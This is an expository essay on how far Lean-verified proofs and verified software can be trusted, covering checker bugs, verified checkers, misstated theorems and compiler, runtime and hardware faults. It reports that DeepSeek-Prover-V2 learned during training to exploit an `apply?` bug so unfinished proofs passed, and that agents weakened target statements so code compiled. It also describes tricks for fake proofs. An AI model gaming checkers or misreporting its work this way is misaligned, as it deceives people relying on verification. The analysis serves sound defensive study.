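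Four of that summer's kernel bugs allowed a false proof that survives export, so only a different checker could stop it. Nanoda rejected the exploits for two of these bugs and accepted the other two, the Collatz proof and the one that read data out of a proof. Four exploits are too few to estimate a rate, and each was built deliberately. A second checker that stops half of the attacks is still useful, but it falls far short of the one-in-a-million figure.

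Paulson's explanation of why kernels grow is harder to accept. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. Lean 3 stored its proofs too, but it translated nested inductive types into simpler ones outside the kernel, whereas Lean 4 handles them inside it. The extra kernel features therefore look like the problem, and a system can store proofs without them. Metamath, a much older system, stores every step of every proof and still needs only a few hundred lines of checking code. (Lean 3's record does flatter it, since nobody searched that kernel with today's AI models.)

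Paulson also wondered why dependent type theories, such as Lean's, don't derive such features from something more basic. Within three weeks Breitner had published a tool that does so for Lean. Starting from five simple inductive types, including equality and the natural numbers, it constructs any other inductive type that Lean allows and proves that the construction obeys the expected rules. So the "honest toil" Paulson recommends is possible in Lean. Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel, which suggests they accept his advice about its size, though not necessarily his objection to stored proofs.

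Paulson has a strong case about the computing resources required. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 61.6 gigabytes. De Moura writes that the current approach to external checking does not scale to the largest developments, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. He writes that it will need a binary format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

### What a proof about a checker establishes

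If checkers may share bugs, adding more of them gives diminishing returns. A *verified checker* comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, whatever it accepts is correct. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, including ones nobody has thought of.

Paulson chooses Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, for the highest assurance. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle produces follows from the rules of its logic and is true in a suitable universe of sets. They had to assume that such a universe exists. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so the proof covers the machine code as well as the source code.

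For Rocq, Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker in the MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq. They wrote the proof in Rocq itself and assumed that every computation in the logic eventually stops, which implies that the logic is consistent. Their 2020 version covers most of the logic but leaves out some features, such as modules. It also takes the termination check for recursive functions as given and assumes it has certain properties. This gap is significant because that check accepted the proof of False that Schepler and Dénès found in 2013.

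Carneiro has the same aim for lean4lean. His 2019 proof that Lean's logic is sound doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, because kernel support for nested inductive types and a new equality rule for records changed the theory. *Lean4Lean* takes this as a warning that everyone makes mistakes in both theory and code, and that the remedy is a process that catches them rather than a fresh rewrite. In October 2026 de Moura expected the verification to finish within a few months. In December Breitner passed on a rumour that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it.

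### Con-leche

Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean. His first attempt, begun with Claude on July 30, was a checker that justified each step as it ran. It contained a small LCF-style proof system for set theory and assigned a set [e] to every Lean expression e. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′]. This would have produced a certificate for each run instead of one proof about the program.

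The design was sound but slow. To evaluate a function applied to an input a, the checker substitutes a into the function's body, which is justified only if a lies in the function's domain. The set-theoretic record might show only that the whole expression belongs to some set, which doesn't imply that a is in the domain. The checker therefore had to work out the types of the parts again, a step an ordinary checker can skip. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax" and gave up the design after a few weeks, by which time it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

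Con-leche pays the tax once. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is about *environments*, the collections of definitions and theorems that a checker has accepted. It states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In outline, the model gives each type t a set [t] and ensures that

if con-leche accepts e as having type t, then [e] is a member of [t]

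False has no elements, so the model interprets it as the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can never accept one. The guarantee is stronger than consistency, because every theorem in an accepted environment must be true in the model.

The verified checker con-leche is faster than the official kernel, although verified programs are often slow. De Moura reports that it executes 31% fewer instructions than the kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

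The theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the Arena it declined a large valid test file called cedar, which the official kernel accepts.

### The limit from Gödel's theorem

Every proof about a checker described so far rests on an assumption about the checker's logic that no better proof could remove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If Lean could prove, without such an assumption, that a checker for its full logic never accepts False, it would prove its own logic consistent. The assumption therefore has to come from outside Lean. Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory used for its model is consistent.

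One might hope to make do with an ordinary, weaker set theory. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows how little room there is. ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. Carneiro proved that a small part of Lean's logic, with two universes and the rule that every statement is either true or false, already proves that ZF is consistent. Suppose that ZF could in turn prove Lean's logic consistent. Then ZF could reason as follows:

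1. If ZF were inconsistent, there would be a finite derivation of a contradiction in it. Lean can verify any such derivation, so Lean would prove "ZF is inconsistent".
2. Lean also proves "ZF is consistent", so Lean's logic would contradict itself.
3. Lean's logic is consistent, by supposition. Therefore ZF is consistent.

ZF would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids unless ZF is inconsistent. Before this result, it was reasonable to expect that the logic without the axiom of choice would be much weaker than ZF, and that dropping the axiom would therefore avoid the problem.

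In practice the assumption is mild, because few mathematicians expect the set theory to be contradictory. By accepting it, Con-leche's users avoid having to trust thousands of lines of kernel code.

### Checking con-leche with the official kernel

The official Lean kernel checks con-leche's proof, even though con-leche exists because people doubted that kernel. Whether this is circular depends on what they doubted.

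The argument holds up fairly well against programming mistakes in the official kernel. Con-leche's proof is one fixed file. A kernel bug matters only if this file triggers it and con-leche also has a fault that the proof should have excluded. Even then, a false theorem has to exploit that fault. Without con-leche, any new proof that triggers a bug in the official kernel yields a false theorem directly. Other kernels can also check the file. The Arena's valid tests include a 669-megabyte export of con-leche, which nanoda and lean4lean both accept. If that export contains the consistency proof, as its size suggests, the proof does not depend on the official kernel alone.

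Nothing suggests that the proof passes by exploiting a kernel bug, and such an exploit would have to work on several kernels. But an AI model wrote the proof, and similar models are good at finding kernel bugs, which is a reason for someone other than Claude to examine the proof's structure.

If Lean's logic were inconsistent, one could use it to prove any checker sound, including a bad one, and every correct kernel would accept the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) presents con-leche and con-ron as an answer to concerns that Lean's logic might have flaws. The machine check alone cannot answer those concerns, but the argument follows a set-theoretic model that Carneiro worked out on paper, so mathematicians can assess it without trusting Lean.

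Bresolin and Mamino proved a link between Lean's logic and set theory, which offers further support that does not depend on con-leche. The link covers the Riemann hypothesis, which has equivalent forms that concern only whole numbers.

### Con-ron and the remaining trust in compilers

Con-leche's theorem is about its source code, which the computer does not run directly. Lean's compiler translates the code, and the result relies on Lean's runtime, including a library for large whole numbers. A fault in either could make the program accept something that the verified algorithm would reject. (The false proof that Trail of Bits published exploited a fault of this general kind, outside the kernel.)

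Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses this risk. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof that passes because of a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime would also pass con-ron only if Rust's had a matching bug, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

The two programs are independent only in this respect. They use the same algorithm and depend on the same consistency proof, so a gap in that proof would affect both. They also decline the same cedar file. Con-ron's guarantee also depends on Aeneas representing the Rust program faithfully. Nanoda has no proof, but its code and design are separate, so it still protects against mistakes that con-leche and con-ron might share. For memory faults, `lake check --paranoid` adds a version of the official kernel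 that stops when it detects memory corruption.

Candle handles the compiler more thoroughly, since its proof covers the machine code. No Lean kernel has such a proof yet, although de Moura says his team wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines. Nobody could read it in time to judge it, so acceptance depended on the checkers almost from the first hour. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that day's results:

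| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 files |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | still running at the last update |
| nanoda | accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche, latest development version | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
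| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | declined |

The shipped versions neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not yet support one inductive type in it. The newer con-leche did support that type. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof, along with several that third parties had written in other languages. The communities declared full confidence in the result.

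That confidence is justified as far as checking goes. If the proof is invalid, the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche all wrongly accepted it. Con-leche could fail only through a gap in its consistency proof, a fault in its compiler, runtime or hardware, or a contradiction in set theory. It is also much harder to hide an exploit in Alpöge's proof than in the short files that broke Lean in the summer, because all of these programs examined the same exported file or its compiled equivalent, and most of them had already received fixes for the known bugs.

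## Valid proofs of the wrong statement, and proofs written to deceive

If the kernels that accepted Alpöge's proof are right, its formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Somebody still has to decide whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. A kernel has no access to what the statement's author meant, so even a perfect kernel cannot establish premise 1.

### Misstatements that have proofs

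Xena gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile.

This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is worse. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value, even where mathematicians leave it undefined, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 in the natural numbers. The claim "a − b ≥ 0 for all a and b" therefore has a trivial proof there, although it fails for ordinary subtraction.

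A theorem is also easy to prove if its hypotheses contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a typing error set the lower limit of the two-neuron classifier's input range above the upper limit, no inputs would satisfy the specification, and a sound verifier could return "true" for any network. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a real case involving a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A judge called the statement faithful after it was translated back into English, but a later review of the proof found that two hypotheses could not both hold. The project now replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tries the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. This test can miss a vacuous proof, for instance if the proof mentions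 the original conclusion when deriving the contradiction.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure AI provers. Across 13 versions with about 10,000 problems, their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults. Of these, 398 had a machine-checkable certificate of an error, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. The versions overlap, so the count includes repeats and doesn't give an error rate.

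No program of this kind can reliably detect a statement that is true and meaningful but weaker than the original. One problem in the collections is to prove an inequality and find when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version includes only the inequality.

### How much there is to read

Someone who knows Lean can judge the Fermat example in seconds, but other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what that statement means. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines.

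Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a list. If a faulty definition removed a group from the list, the theorem would normally become false and have no proof, so the proof is good evidence against that kind of error. But it is poor evidence against a faulty definition that makes the list too long, because the theorem would then be easier to prove.

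Sometimes the formal statement covers only part of the paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so this is incomplete work rather than deception. Still, a reader who assumes that the Lean code states the paper's main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight.

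AI agents can also weaken statements as they work. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this *statement drift* in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*. Their agents spent 63 days writing 126,367 lines of Lean to prove part of a major theorem in quantum complexity theory. By April 29, only one explicit gap remained, but 114 of the 283 target statements were still unsettled. For example, the paper proves that two expressions for an operator are equal, but the agents had defined the first expression to be the second, which made the equation trivially true. They had also assumed the existence of an object that a lemma was supposed to construct. The code compiled despite these changes. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of explicit gaps rose from one to ten before it fell to zero.

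Many of these errors were found because later steps needed what the weakened lemmas no longer provided. No later step depends on the final theorem, so an error in its statement would not be found this way. Lu and colleagues had one of the original paper's authors audit the final statement, and they reviewed the definitions it depends on, down to Lean's primitives. This is a lot of work, but much less than reading the whole proof.

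### What the screen shows

A reader judges a theorem by the text on the screen, which code outside the kernel translates from the kernel's formula. Wiedijk named a failure of this translation *Pollack-inconsistency*, after Pollack's warning about it. A system is Pollack-inconsistent if reading the displayed text of its theorems back in would give a contradiction, which can happen even when the kernel is flawless and the logic is consistent.

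The simplest way to make a valid proof misleading in Lean is to change the notation. If a file makes the symbol "5" stand for the number 4, the kernel can correctly accept a proof of a formula that appears as 2 + 2 = 5. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, presents seven small files that all compile in Lean 4.34.1, five of which appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven use misleading definitions or types. The official kernel and nanoda both correctly accept those three, and the only way to detect the trick is to read the definitions.

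An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a file that declares a conjecture as an axiom can "prove" it in one step. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three: propositional extensionality, a form of the axiom of choice, and one for constructing quotients. A gap in a proof, which Lean users mark with `sorry`, appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

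The list also shows which proofs rely on Lean's compiler. To save time, a proof can run a calculation as compiled code and have the kernel accept the result. Hanson shows how this can go wrong with a value called `tralse`, which the file defines as true but tells the compiler to treat as false. The kernel can then prove that `tralse` is true while the compiled code evaluates it to false, and this contradiction proves False. In Lean versions up to 4.28.0, proofs that use the compiler this way have `Lean.trustCompiler` in the list.

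A change in the list of axioms can be harmless. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an audit of 26 Lean files behind the website's own pages, found that after a Lean update the axiom of choice appeared in the list for one unchanged theorem, because the library now proved a minor fact differently. It also found 13 claims on those pages that went beyond what the files prove.

### Lean's four levels of checking

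The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof is a genuine attempt, though it and the code around it may contain mistakes. A malicious proof goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious, which is a precaution and not a finding about AI models. The distinction determines which of four checks to use. Each check adds to the ones above it:

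| Check | What it adds | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a complete proof of this theorem | Gaps and extra axioms in earlier theorems |
| Printed axioms | A list of all gaps and axioms, including those in earlier theorems | Theorems that a metaprogram added without a kernel check |
| lean4checker | The kernel rechecks the stored proofs | Corrupted compiled files, and notation that changes what the statement means |
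| comparator | The theorem matches a statement that the user wrote separately | A mistake in that statement, and faults in Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator or the sandbox |

To use comparator, the user writes a *challenge file* containing the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The proof comes in a separate, untrusted file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also specifies which axioms to permit and can turn on nanoda as a second kernel.

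Comparator compiles the untrusted file in a sandbox, because Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile. It exports the result as text and reads that text outside the sandbox. It then sends the proof to the kernel and compares the theorem with the one in the challenge file. The 2 + 2 = 5 trick fails because "5" has its normal meaning in the challenge file, so the two formulas differ.

SafeVerify, a similar tool, also compares a submission with a reference file, but it reads Lean's compiled files. In January 2026, both SafeVerify and lean4checker accepted Hanson's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relied on a corrupted number. Comparator rejected it because exporting the number as text turned it into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, for which the proof failed. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving, who helped build comparator, argued in the same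 discussion that a tool cannot consistently withstand such attacks if it loads compiled files that an attacker may have written.

The manual once reserved comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards, but now recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. Comparator still depends on the challenge file stating the theorem correctly. If the user copies the misstated Fermat theorem into that file, comparator will check for a proof of the misstated version.

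### When the formal proof differs from the written one

If the formal statement is right and every checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true, but the accompanying paper may still contain mistakes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a "proof" that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof does not support the argument it was meant to translate.

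They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. Another bound has an extra quantity and a different proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They argue that the written proof needs the usual peer review, though they do not claim it is wrong.

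They are right, and it matters to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma. The weaker bound was enough for the Lean proof, so the extra derivative did no harm there. But this Lean theorem does not prove the paper's bound with m + 4 derivatives, so a mathematician who cites that bound cannot rely on the theorem to support it.

The theoretical claim by Bastounis and colleagues is less worrying in practice. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But a result about all possible texts doesn't prevent people from comparing one paper with one proof. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the two passages they suspected, it took a little over three minutes per passage to describe the discrepancies.

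Formalisation can also reveal errors in a paper if the people in charge insist that the code follow the paper. Lu and colleagues recorded 25 places where the paper and the Lean code initially disagreed. Some were faults in the code and others in the paper. For example, the published theorem allowed a parameter k to be 0, which made its error bound 0, and a simple counterexample showed that the theorem was false in that case.

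### Whether AI provers exploit checkers unprompted

De Moura wrote in March 2026 that some AI systems try to exploit checkers. Breitner called the concern theoretical and attributed apparent cases to publicity stunts. In December, Breitner had still not seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker unless asked. The best-documented evidence, from the training of one prover, supports de Moura's general point.

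*Reinforcement learning* trains a prover by rewarding it for proofs that the checking software accepts. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 this way, and the model learned to use `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for useful facts and is supposed to be temporary. If it stays in a finished proof, it counts as a gap, like `sorry`. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress the usual warning, so an unfinished proof appeared to succeed. They found this use of `apply?` in at least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed, one on the miniF2F benchmark and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

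The 7-billion-parameter version of the model had outperformed the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems about cardinal numbers. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller version may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the larger one had not. DeepSeek discussed the bug in a revised paper, and *Prover Agent* (2025) uses the corrected results from that revision.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later audited the smaller model's PutnamBench proofs. They removed proofs that compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`, but whose printed axioms included `sorryAx`:

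| Attempts per problem | Removed from plain sampling | Removed from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

In plain sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently, while in tree search a program directs further attempts towards proof plans that have scored well. The higher numbers for tree search would be expected if searching for accepted proofs also finds more false ones, but Bodla and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search method.

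Nobody had asked the DeepSeek model to cheat, and it need not have intended to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward. Breitner's observation is compatible with this case if it concerns agents that deliberately look for kernel bugs. The DeepSeek model exploited the software around the kernel, and the AI systems that found kernel bugs in 2026 were mostly used by people looking for them. There is no well-documented case of a model exploiting a kernel bug on its own initiative.

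Some developers already check more than whether a proof compiles. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), for example, reports tests that also checked whether the model had altered the theorem it was supposed to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend building the strictest available checks into the training reward. They doubt that comparator would have stopped the `apply?` trick, but it should reject at least the proofs that Bodla and Yang removed, since `sorryAx` is not on its usual list of permitted axioms. Printing the axioms, which takes one line of code, was enough to expose those proofs.

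## Compilers, runtimes, hardware and side channels beneath verified software

A checked proof about a program usually concerns its source code, but the user runs machine code on a chip, together with unverified libraries. Premise 5 is that all of these behave as the proof assumes, and every layer below the source code has at some point violated that assumption.

### Compilers

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. The theorem covers programs without *undefined behaviour*, which means operations that the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. If CompCert successfully compiles such a program, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

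Ordinary compilers have no such theorem. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, as OpFuzz does with SMT solvers. Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the standard, because compilers are allowed to disagree about those. In three years it found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One version of GCC, the usual compiler on Linux, miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

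Two unrelated compilers never gave the same wrong output, unlike the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because most compiler bugs are in the stage that rewrites the program in an internal language, and each compiler has its own. (Deep-learning compilers are harder to compare this way, since even correct ones round differently.)

Csmith also found wrong code from CompCert. One function returned the result of

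−1 <= (1 && x)

The right side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0 because it treated the comparison as unsigned, and in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepares the C source code for the verified part.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The description did not limit the offset, so the proof held for an instruction that the real processor does not have. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction.

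Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through everything that CompCert's guarantee depends on. Their inventory includes:

- Rocq's kernel, the tool that translates CompCert from Rocq into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler
- the formal definitions of C and of each processor's instructions
- the unverified code that prepares the source and writes out the assembly code
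- the assembler, the linker, and the conventions for calling code from other compilers
- the system's memory allocator, which the proof assumes never runs out of memory

None of the bugs they found were in the verified parts of CompCert. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints assembly instructions. In a variant for the KVX processor, this step printed "nand" instructions as "and". In the main version, the routine for copying a block of memory mishandled some combinations of registers on four processor families, and the wrong code compiled and linked without a warning.

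Some faults had not yet caused harm. The formal description omitted some of the registers that certain instructions overwrite, but CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. A developer could have added a common optimisation that stored important values in them, completed the correctness proof, and ended up with a compiler that generates wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that academics pay too much attention to the translation into OCaml. They know of no bug in that translation that made CompCert miscompile a program, and they would rather see people test the processor descriptions against real processors. Users can also reduce their risk by using only features the proof covers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants that strictly avoids CompCert's unproved extensions.

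CakeML, the language Candle runs on, instead aims to shrink the trusted base itself. Its compiler is a function defined inside the proof assistant HOL4. The developers ran this function inside HOL4 on the compiler's own source code, which produced machine code and a theorem that this machine code implements the compiler. This process uses no unverified translation or outside compiler.

Monniaux and Boulmé question whether generating machine code directly is safer. Millions of runs have tested OCaml's code generator, whereas a code generator for a few verified projects has far fewer users to notice a mistake in its processor model. CakeML has had an offset problem like CompCert's, on the MIPS-64 processor. Their objection is somewhat weaker when the proof also covers the processor. In 2019, Andreas Lööw and colleagues connected CakeML's proof to a verified processor called Silver, described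 in the hardware language Verilog. That removes the gap between the compiler's model and the processor design, but only for this simple processor. Users still have to trust the tools that turn the design into a circuit, and the circuit itself.

### A backdoor that is not in the source

Compilers can also be wrong on purpose. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a C compiler with a backdoor that appears in no source code:

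1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and compiled it to accept an extra password.
2. He added a second change so that the compiler also recognised its own source code, and inserted both changes whenever it compiled itself.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and restored the original source.

Anyone who then compiled the clean source got another compromised compiler. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had warned of this in a 1974 security review of the operating system Multics. Verifying source code does not protect against this attack, so even CompCert's proof would not guarantee correct compilation if a compromised OCaml compiler had built CompCert.

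Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for such backdoors. In the simplest case, a compiler executable A is supposed to be the result of compiling source code S with an earlier copy of itself. The tester needs a second, unrelated compiler T:

1. Compile S with T to get the executable B. B contains different instructions from A, because T generates code differently, but it should behave as S specifies.
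2. Compile S with B to get the executable C.

If the compiler binary A matches its source code S, then A and C are both outputs of a compiler that behaves as S specifies, given S as input, so they should match bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, C lacks it and the files differ. The second compiler, T, can be slow and can have bugs or even backdoors of its own, as long as they don't affect this test. The compiler being tested also has to be deterministic, because something as small as a timestamp in its output can make the files differ when there is no backdoor.

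Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. In 2022, Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer used it to rule out such a backdoor in a version of the OCaml compiler. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so the test would not catch a backdoor written openly in the source. The test also relies on the hardware, and Thompson expected a well-hidden bug in microcode, the processor's built-in low-level code, to be almost impossible to detect.

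### Interfaces and runtimes

Verified programs still have to read files and send messages, usually through a thin layer of unverified code called a *shim*. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim |
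|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the shim bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the network or the disk. Verdi's shim worked only if the operating system delivered a client's whole request at once, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the shim used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a second copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one.

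The tool bugs were more alarming because they affected the verification result. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's report only as far as the first line it recognised, which gave the number of errors. If the underlying solver, Z3, had crashed, that number was zero and the crash appeared on a later line, so the build program reported success for any program, even one that asserted False. IronFleet also shipped with incompatible library files that made Z3 crash on startup, so this could happen in ordinary use. The fault was in a few lines of text processing, and improving the solver or the logic would not have prevented it.

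The zip program from the first section, lean-zip, had faults at an interface and in the runtime. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem covers only files compressed by lean-zip itself, but an attacker can send any file.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not know that the code was verified, then asked it to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but did find two bugs elsewhere.

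One was the runtime bug behind the 23-byte buffer. Lean's runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory to store n bytes. A 64-bit number wraps around to 0 after 2^64 − 1, so when a file's stated size is n = 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 at the time, so other Lean programs were exposed too.

The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no specification. The parser tried to allocate as much memory as the file's header specified without checking that size, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual size of the file.

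A runtime can also return a wrong value without crashing. Lean proofs use a function's logical definition, but compiled programs may run a separate, faster version that is supposed to match it. In September 2026, Trail of Bits found a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a string. When the requested part began at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

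The "proof" applied this function to a string and derived a contradiction, because the extracted part was empty under Lean's ordinary evaluation but not under compiled evaluation. The printed list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem within about three hours and removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

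Avoiding compiled evaluation protects a mathematician, but not someone who runs a program verified in Lean, because that program is compiled. If the program called this function with such a position, it could return a result that its proof rules out. Con-ron, the Rust version of the checker con-leche, is meant to guard against such faults.

### Cryptographic libraries in 2026

Cryptographic code is one of the main commercial applications of verification because it is small, precisely specified and dangerous to get wrong. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

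One of the four concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands a compressed number y to 3329 · y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round this way by adding half the divisor, then dividing and dropping the remainder. The divisor here is 2^d, so the program should add 2^(d−1). Cryspen's formal specification instead added 1,664, which is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0.

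The library's running code did this correctly, so a proof that it meets the specification should have failed and exposed the error. But as Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains, the build settings made the verifier accept that module's proofs without checking them. The verifier also accepted, without checking, a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module containing this lemma as verified for correctness.

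Cryspen disputes this picture. Bhargavan (2026) states in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that people had found no bugs in libcrux's verified code, and that every change must pass a fresh verification of all the code. The first claim is defensible if "verified" excludes modules whose proofs nobody checked, but then the documentation overstated how much was verified. The second is hard to reconcile with what Symbolic Software reported after searching the repository, where it found no automated job that turned on checking for the slow modules. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, sells security services and was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, but anyone can inspect the build settings.

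Mistakes also reached running code. Symbolic Software (2026) found that a size check required by ML-DSA, another post-quantum standard, never took effect in libcrux's code for checking signatures. Cryspen fixed this and a second departure from the standard in March 2026.

### Hardware

Proofs about software assume that the processor does what its manual specifies. In 2021, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines silently computed wrong results. One core made an error in AES encryption that its own decryption reversed, so a round-trip test on that core would have passed. Any other machine decrypted text encrypted on that core to gibberish.

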